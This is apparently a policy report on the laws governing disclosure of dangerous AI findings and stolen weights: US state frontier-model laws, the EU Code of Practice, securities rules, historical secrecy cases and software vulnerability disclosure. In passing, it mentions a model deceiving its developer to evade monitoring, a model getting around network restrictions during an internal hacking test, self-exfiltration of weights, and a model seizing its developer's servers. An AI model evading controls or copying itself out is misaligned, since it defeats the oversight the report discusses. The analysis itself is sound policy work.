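Three US states have passed very similar laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53* (2025) came first and took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day as New York's, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

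All three laws require developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state. The term covers theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury; a loss of control that causes death or injury; and harm from a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the only event on the list that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

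The Hugging Face intrusion shows how narrow this definition is. No published account mentions an injury or losses close to a billion dollars. Only the clause on deception could have applied, and only if getting around network restrictions during a hacking test counts as deceiving OpenAI.

California requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires them to report to an office within the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so delaying a formal conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. Illinois uses the same period and reasonable-belief test, but developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. In all three states, a developer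 that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights doesn't count as one until somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the rule therefore doesn't require a developer to warn anyone that thieves seem about to use a stolen model.

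When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card. Lending the model to outside evaluators does not count as a release. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

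Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into a water utility. The quarterly summary only has to cover the risk from using the model inside the company, not everything the model could do for an outside attacker. That gives the developer an argument for leaving the finding out, but a weak one, since the Hugging Face intrusion happened during internal testing. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted the government to be able to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and these summaries are the law's main way of achieving that for unreleased models.

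A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted text for five years. *Phillippi* similarly required the CIA to explain its secrecy publicly in as much detail as it could. But if merely marking a redaction would reveal the finding, a developer could argue that the phrase "to the extent permitted" excuses it from marking the redaction at all. That reading would come close to creating a statutory right to refuse to confirm or deny, though a court might well reject it as too generous.

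Developers have less room to redact what they send the state, because the laws permit redactions only in what they publish. In return, all three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Each state will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies train frontier models, even an anonymous entry might be easy to trace. Officials must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's security.

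The laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Answering "we neither confirm nor deny" is probably lawful because it makes no claim about risk. Answering "none of the models we offer can do this" is legally riskier if an unreleased model can. Saying "we never discuss unreleased models" is also legally riskier for a company that has discussed one before, as OpenAI did with Astra.

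The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only each state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a company with revenue above $500 million. For a company at that threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A developer's own safety framework may bind it more than these fines suggest. Large developers must publish a framework, and they face penalties if they don't follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to announce whenever a model reaches the highest capability threshold, refusing to say whether one has done so would break the law. To keep the option of refusing on some topic, a developer has to write that exception into the framework in advance. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors and let them see the unredacted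 documents.

California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer that tested a model under a federal contract with secrecy terms might therefore have no duty to report to California, and the public could not easily find out that the contract existed.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a dangerous test result does not count as one. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only that duty.

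The details are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may choose another way to show that they comply with the Act, and that the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model.

A signatory's reporting deadline depends on the harm its model's involvement led to. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. In the report, the signatory must state what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what it is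 doing in response. It may redact only what other EU law requires it to. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final version within 60 days of the resolution.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but whether this will hold in practice "remains to be seen", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

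The Code treats stolen weights much more strictly than the US states do. It lists the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among the breaches that signatories must report within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline applies when the model's involvement "led to" the breach, which fits a model copying itself out better than it fits theft by a person. But the bracketed "self" suggests that the drafters meant both, and a cautious developer would report either.

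Signatories must also give the AI Office a Model Report on the model's tests and risks by the time they put the model on the market. They may redact it only if national security law requires them to. They must publish a summary, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove material from it to protect their safeguards or commercial secrets.

A finding about an unreleased model can reach the AI Office earlier if it undermines the case for a model already on sale. For example, testers might use a better method on the new model and realise that they had underestimated the old one. The signatory must then revise the old model's report within a reasonable time and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the finding does not affect the case for a released model, the Code sets no deadline for reporting it before the new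 model is released.

### "No comment" and half-truths

Investors have no general right to know everything a company knows. The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids a company from making untrue statements about important facts or leaving out facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading. The rule also applies to sales of shares in private companies.

The leading decision on refusing to comment is the U.S. Supreme Court's in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, was discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering. Between October 1977 and November 1978, it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any development that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. Shareholders who sold before the companies announced the merger sued. Basic argued that merger talks don't matter to investors until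 the parties have agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected this argument and held that whether an uncertain event is *material*, or important enough to matter legally, depends on how probable it is and how much it would affect the company.

By the same reasoning, a test result can be material. If a finding creates a 20% chance that a developer will never sell a model it expects to bring in $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion. The Court did not set a formula, but a finding with that effect would probably be important.

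Basic's mistake was to deny the talks when it could have said nothing. In a footnote, the Court wrote that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" is generally "the functional equivalent of silence". The day after the decision, the law firm Wachtell Lipton's *No Comment* (1988) told clients that the ruling showed how important that reply was.

In the same footnote, the Court recognised that "no comment" can reveal the truth if a company always denies false rumours. It left companies to choose their own policy, so a refusal can be lawful and still reveal the secret. An investor who correctly guesses what a refusal means has not been misled. A company's silence also doesn't entitle its executives to trade on information the public doesn't have.

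Langevoort (2025) criticises the footnote's requirement of an existing duty to disclose as "pure dicta", meaning remarks not needed to decide the case. This is a fair criticism, since Basic had not been silent. But the Court relied on the same footnote in a unanimous 2024 decision, so developers can safely treat it as law.

That decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. Its share price fell 41% in 2018, when it announced that customers were renting less storage. An investor argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by leaving out a known trend that another rule required it to report.

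The Court held that investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 for a *pure omission*, in which a company says nothing on a subject, but can sue over a half-truth. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents, and a half-truth to one who eats the cake and tells them only that he had dessert. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, can still punish a company for leaving out information that SEC rules require.

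The Macquarie decision protects an AI developer that flatly refuses to comment better than one that gives a reassuring partial answer. It is usually safe to say "We don't comment on test results," but not to say "Our tests found no serious biological risk" while hiding a cyber finding, if the listener would take that as a summary of all the tests. *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, by the investors' law firm Labaton, argues that the ruling may encourage companies to stay silent about troubling subjects. It suggests that investors may come to depend on analysts who ask pointed questions, because an answer gives investors a statement to sue over. A developer that answers some of those questions and refuses others has to check whether its answers, taken together, give a fair picture.

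### Selling shares and reporting breaches

A company that offers shares to the public must file a *registration statement* describing its business and risks, and silence there gives it much less protection. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if the statement omits an important fact that the rules require, and buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted Section 11 with Rule 10b-5 because Section 11 creates liability for a failure to speak.

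Securities disclosure rules matter for Anthropic and OpenAI as they prepare to go public. They require a company to describe its main risks and any known uncertainty reasonably likely to affect its income substantially. A finding that will probably delay the company's most valuable model could be such an uncertainty. The company would not have to publish the attack, but it might have to disclose that a serious finding threatened the release. If it warned only that future models "may" show dangerous abilities when its testers had already found one, investors could call the warning a half-truth.

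A publicly traded company must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. It must do so within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The form must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but need not include technical details that would hinder the response. The company can delay disclosure only if the US Attorney General decides that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

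The 8-K rule concerns unauthorised events on or through the company's own systems, so it covers stolen weights but not an alarming test result. It could also cover a model that takes control of its developer's servers, if the consequences were serious enough for investors. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reported that in January 2026 lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinise cybersecurity disclosures under its new chairman, Paul Atkins.

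Breach-notification laws protect people whose personal data an intruder has taken. Every US state has one, and the EU's data protection regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator. Model weights are not ordinarily personal data, so these laws may not apply when a thief takes only weights, though they would if the thief also copied customers' conversations.

### Consumer protection and the White House Accord

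The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by leaving out important information. Refusing to discuss a finding is unlikely to deceive anyone by itself, but advertising a product as safe while concealing evidence that it is dangerous could.

The FTC can also demand information from developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company can ask a court to narrow a subpoena, but it can't reply that it will neither confirm nor deny having the documents. So even if no statute requires a developer to report a finding, the government may still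 obtain it by subpoena.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to tell the public what the auditor sees, but a company that falsely tells customers it is keeping these commitments could face a claim for deception.

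### A dangerous finding and a theft

Suppose a large US developer operates in all three states, has signed the EU Code and is publicly traded. On Monday 1 March 2027, its testers find that an unreleased model can break into water utilities without human help. On Wednesday 3 March, its security team discovers that somebody has copied the weights of a different model that is already on sale. The thief took no personal data, and nobody has been hurt. On Friday 5 March, the company decides that the theft is material to investors.

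| Who must hear | Dangerous finding | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | In the next quarterly summary, if it bears on internal use | No incident report unless death or injury results |
| EU AI Office | By release, or earlier if it undermines a report on a released model | By 8 March |
| Investors | In a filing whose rules require it, or where silence would make a statement misleading | By 11 March, on Form 8-K |
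| People whose data the company holds | No duty | No duty, since the thief took none |
| The public | In a summary at release, with permitted redactions | Through the 8-K, which anyone can read |

If a reporter asks about water utilities on 2 March, the company can lawfully refuse to confirm or deny the finding. It can keep refusing until it releases the model, provided it has not promised otherwise in its safety framework, is not selling new shares, and has not said anything that the finding makes misleading. If it never releases the model, it might never have to tell the public.

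The company may also refuse to discuss the theft on 4 March, but it must file the 8-K by 11 March unless the Attorney General has allowed a delay. While it waits, it must not tell customers that its models are secure. A privately owned developer would not have to file an 8-K and could lawfully refuse indefinitely to tell the public about the same theft, even though the AI Office had known since 8 March.

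Now suppose the thief uses the stolen model to disrupt a water plant, and a worker is injured. The company learns of the connection on Monday 26 April. The theft is now a critical safety incident, so the company must tell New York and Illinois by 29 April and California by 11 May. If the thief seems likely to attack again and endanger lives, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The EU deadline could be as short as two days if the disruption was serious and irreversible. All these reports are confidential or go only to officials, so the plant's customers might still learn of the danger from the news.

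## What have past disputes over secret research shown?

Governments have been deciding which research to keep secret for much longer than AI developers have. Some of that research has since become public, so outsiders can now judge whether keeping it secret did any good.

### Who may classify information

The US rules for classifying information are in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The office, part of the National Archives, inspects how agencies handle secrets. The power to decide that new information is secret belongs only to the president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials the president designates, and people to whom they delegate it in writing. Agencies reported 1,661 such delegations in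 the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

To classify information, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. If the official has significant doubt about the need to classify the information, it must stay unclassified.

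For information to be classified, the government must also own it, control it, or have had it produced. An AI company's discovery that its model can break into a water utility therefore doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. It might if the company ran the test under a government contract. A contractor that thinks it has produced information that should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

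The order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the requested records when whether they exist is itself classified, so someone with the proper authority must be able to describe the damage that either answer would do.

Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. They must set a date or event that ends the secrecy, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

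### The hydrogen bomb article

The rule for nuclear weapons information is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is automatically "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes such information as "born secret", meaning classified from conception. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so it could cover the work of a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. Read literally, it could also cover a bomb design that an AI model worked out from textbooks.

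The government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine, in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

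By responding as it did and then suing, the government gave up the "no comment" policy that the Atomic Energy Commission had once used for the same problem. The editors could tell from the department's reply, and everyone else from the lawsuit, that Morland had got important things right. "No comment" would not have stopped the article, but it would have left foreign weapons designers unsure whether to believe a freelance writer.

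In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren barred *The Progressive* from publishing the technical passages of an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build the bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. Only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the first American test. Even if other countries would eventually get it, Warren thought delaying them could matter a great deal. He also saw no plausible reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

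Judge Robert Warren's main argument for blocking The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article in 1979 was the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This argument compares the worst outcomes but leaves out how much the article would change their chances. It would apply equally to a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of nuclear war and a one-in-a-hundred increase. The experts disagreed about the size of the increase. According to an affidavit reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist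 who gave evidence for the government, swore that the design was not in the public literature. Warren declined to appoint independent experts because he thought they would only add more opinions. He proposed mediation by a panel including weapons scientists and journalists, but the parties did not agree to it.

The magazine remained under court orders for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much the same design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts. No higher court decided whether the government can enforce the "born secret" rule against someone who used only public sources.

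The case supports the view that a court may stop someone from publishing weapon details, at least for a while. It also suggests that such details are hard to keep secret once outsiders can piece them together, and that a public attempt to suppress them leads more people to try to work them out. It only weakly supports refusing to confirm a finding, because nobody was trying to hide that hydrogen bombs existed.

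### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Until the 1970s, the NSA had little competition from American universities in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Three researchers at MIT devised RSA the following year.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that presenting cryptographic research at international meetings might break weapons export rules. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied asking him to. MIT nevertheless stopped posting copies of the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers considered the risk. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work for them because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor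 would be easier to defend.

The government also had a stronger power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it order a patent applicant not to disclose an invention. In 1978 it issued such orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and to a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler. It withdrew both within months, after public protests. That year Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring academics to get an export licence before publishing cryptography research was probably unconstitutional.

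Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, turned to negotiation. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, proposed a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but the researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm research.

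The compromise let the NSA explain a specific danger to an author but gave it no veto, and open research continued to grow. The compromise could not keep a paper secret once the author had shared it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed. But outside readers already had a copy, and one of them passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

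Open research on public-key cryptography had large benefits, since the technology now protects online banking and much else. The costs are harder to judge. Better public ciphers probably made some foreign messages unreadable to the NSA, but the agency would keep evidence of that loss secret.

Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, but the government did not reveal this until 1997. Academics had independently made the same discoveries by 1977. Keeping a finding unconfirmed for decades can therefore give its discoverers only a few years' lead.

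The comparison with the cryptography findings of 2026 has an important limit. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT researchers had invented new ways to protect messages, which could be published without endangering people who used older methods. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in systems people already relied on.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced mutations and passed the virus from ferret to ferret. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin combined a bird flu gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic strain. The two teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

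In 2011, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses altered to spread between ferrets. That December, the board recommended that the journals confirm the findings by publishing the general conclusions, but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Refusing to confirm the findings was no longer possible, because Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, had already described his result at a conference.

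The board could only advise. The journals were willing to consider redaction if public health researchers who needed the details could still get them, but nobody found a workable way to do this. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and export controls and freedom of information laws were also obstacles. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

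In March the board read revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that the viruses were less deadly in ferrets than many readers had assumed. Members also heard that the mutations could help scientists monitor wild viruses, and recognised that there was still no way to share the details selectively. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been set up to produce that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent *Science* his revised paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

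The dispute suggests that a developer that confirms a dangerous finding needs a way to choose "qualified" defenders and deliver the details to them before it promises to do so. The board had new information and a clearer account of the experiments when it reversed its first recommendation, so the reversal does not prove that the recommendation was wrong. The absence of any known attack does not prove that publication was safe either, because few people could have used the papers.

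### Classified or unrestricted

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open scientific exchange. In 1982 the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers due to be presented at an engineering conference in San Diego, and their authors withdrew more than 100 of them. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded the same year that universities were responsible for very little of the damaging transfer. It recommended leaving most research open, classifying a little, and putting limited restrictions on a small grey area.

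In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which dropped the grey area between classified and unrestricted research. It made classification the means of controlling the results of federally funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Unclassified research of this kind was to remain unrestricted unless a statute provided otherwise. The George W. Bush administration confirmed in 2001 that the policy still applied.

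The directive supports clear rules that researchers know in advance. A scientist who accepts an unclassified grant can expect to publish, and an official who wants secrecy has to follow the classification rules and give a proper reason. The directive is less helpful for findings that should be withheld only briefly, such as an unfixed software flaw, because classification is poorly suited to a 90-day delay.

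Officials also kept finding ways to restrict unclassified information. In the 1990s, Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The commission counted more than 50 markings still in use for "sensitive" unclassified information. A House subcommittee had counted 62 in 1971. Most of this information had nothing to do with university research, but the count shows how hard it is to make officials either classify information or leave it unrestricted.

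The directive gives an AI company little protection because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, whose results a company or sponsor ordinarily restricts. Most unpublished work on a commercial model is proprietary.

### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

The Moynihan Commission concluded in 1997 that the US system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". It put the cost of protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion in 1995, about half of it paid by industry. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) quoted the commission's complaint that federal secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret".

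Many people with access have guessed how much of this secrecy is unnecessary, but nobody has measured it. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, which obtains and publishes declassified records, collected their guesses for a congressional hearing (Blanton, 2005). A senior Pentagon official put unnecessary classification at about half, and the head of the Information Security Oversight Office put it at more than half. Thomas Kean, who had chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, who served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

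The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-57* repeats estimates that 50% to 90% of classified documents do not need protection, and puts the cost of the classification system at more than $18 billion a year. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they are impressions, some from people who had read only the files on one subject. The estimates also combine documents that never needed protection with documents that no longer do.

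Appeals provide firmer evidence. A panel of officials from the main national security departments hears appeals when agencies refuse declassification requests or fail to answer them. In fiscal year 2024 it considered 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, or 79% in total, and agreed with the agency on the other 7. This rate cannot be applied to all secrets, because people appeal when they expect to win, and some of the documents were old, including a set on US involvement in Laos in 1961. Still, agencies had not released these documents, and other government officials decided that most could be released at least in part.

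Appeals are slow. More than 1,200 were waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals and closed 44 for other reasons, while 34 new ones arrived. At that rate the backlog would take about 50 years to clear. The Information Security Oversight Office has since told the panel's staff to look for rulings that could settle many appeals at once.

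Inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined that year. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure is evidence of carelessness rather than needless secrecy.

Incentives explain much of the excess secrecy. Goitein (2023) told the Senate that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying too much. Some secrecy has worse motives. Senator John Kerry, who had reviewed thousands of classified pages about missing prisoners of war, thought no more than a couple of hundred still needed protection. The rest, he said in remarks quoted by the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, were often secret "to hide negative political information". Obama's order forbids this, as earlier orders had, but an outsider can hardly enforce the rule without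 seeing the document.

Time limits have not solved the problem either. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, complained that interviews conducted by the 9/11 Commission were still secret more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes. The Moynihan Commission had recommended a law to govern classification and a 10-year limit on secrecy unless an agency renewed it. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations were never carried out.

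The commission mainly argued that too much secrecy makes real secrets less safe. People who see trivial documents marked secret stop taking the marking seriously, and leaks become routine. A developer faces a similar problem if it refuses to answer whole categories of questions so that no single refusal reveals anything. A wider category requires employees to keep quiet about a larger number of harmless facts, so they may respect the rule less. A narrow category, such as unfixed weaknesses in widely used encryption, limits this problem.

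### Has secrecy slowed the spread of weapons?

The commission also accepted that some secrecy had worked, citing Allied code-breaking in the Second World War. The best early example in nuclear physics is the unpublished measurement of carbon. Publishing it might have led German scientists to a practical reactor.

France did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968, almost sixteen years after the United States, and its designers had spent years on unpromising ideas. Pierre Billaud, a French weapons scientist, later recalled that in 1967 a British official, William Cook, let them know that a design already proposed by their colleague Michel Carayol was the right one. If Billaud's account is correct, the French needed little more than confirmation. That would be unusually direct evidence that confirmation can help a capable team choose among several ideas, although the French might have settled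 on Carayol's design soon anyway.

Other evidence suggests that secrecy about designs delays others less than its defenders hope. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired young physicists with no knowledge of weapons secrets and asked them to design an atomic bomb from public literature. Within about three years they produced a design that the laboratory thought would work. Unlike the first bomb designers, however, they had the advantage of knowing from the start that such a bomb was possible.

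The effect of secrecy is difficult to separate from that of other obstacles. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium and factories to process it, and it may face sanctions if others find out. Those obstacles probably explain much of the slow spread of nuclear weapons. They also make the comparison with AI uncertain in a way that favours secrecy, because a working attack on a cipher or a water utility may need only a computer. Once the steps are public, little else may stop an attacker, but that is mainly an argument for withholding the steps.

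### How an AI developer differs

A developer has no legal power to classify information. It can bind its employees and contractors with confidentiality agreements, but it can't stop a rival or an independent researcher from publishing the same discovery. The limits on government classification don't apply to it either. No executive order requires it to identify the damage an answer would cause, or forbids it to stay silent to avoid embarrassment.

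The government may make some of these decisions for developers. In June 2026, section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. If officials classify a result and share it with the developer, the company may be legally barred from discussing it. A reporter might not be able to tell that the refusal rested on an official's judgement rather than the company's.

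A developer also has no declassification schedule. A US official who classifies a document must normally set a date for declassifying it, though agencies often miss that date. A company can leave a finding unconfirmed forever, and if it goes bankrupt or deletes the records, there may be nothing left to release. Outsiders cannot appeal to a panel like the one that released most of the documents it reviewed in 2024.

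Finally, a developer can make or lose money by refusing to confirm or deny a finding. A rumour that its model can break encryption may attract investors, and concealing a failure may protect a product launch. Government officials can also have a stake in secrecy, as Kerry's prisoner-of-war files suggest, but they don't usually own shares whose value depends on it.

Officials who classify a document must ordinarily mark it with who made the decision, a brief reason and when the secrecy ends. A press officer who tells a reporter "we neither confirm nor deny" leaves no such record unless the company chooses to keep one.

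## How far do the rules for disclosing software flaws fit AI findings?

People who look for software flaws have had to handle dangerous findings for decades. Many of them follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after a fix or a deadline. Everyone involved knows from the start when the secrecy is due to end.

### From private report to publication

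Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the controller that runs a water utility's pumps and privately tells the vendor, the company that makes the controller. Both keep the flaw secret for a period, called an embargo, while the vendor writes a patch and sends it to customers. The researcher then publishes an account of the flaw, which gives utilities a reason to install the patch and helps other engineers avoid the same mistake. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

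A vendor that doesn't want to spend money or admit mistakes could prolong the embargo indefinitely. The researcher therefore sets a deadline in advance and publishes when it passes, whether or not a patch exists. If the vendor never replies, the researcher can give notice and publish, or ask a coordinator to help reach the vendor.

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard, as fixing a weak cipher probably would. CERT/CC argues against keeping flaws secret until a fix exists, as some people would prefer, because researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to release what they know to make the vendor act.

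Under its *90+30 policy*, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that customers have time to install it. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 40, the team publishes on day 70. If there is no patch, it publishes on day 90. The team may allow 14 more days for a patch that is nearly ready, and it cuts the 90 days to 7 if attackers are already using the flaw.

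### Announcing only that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing that flaws exist long before publishing their details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the change for the team, explained that many fixes are slow to reach users. For example, a chip maker may repair its software months before the phone makers who use the chip pass the repair on to their customers. Phone makers who know that a fix is coming can ask for it.

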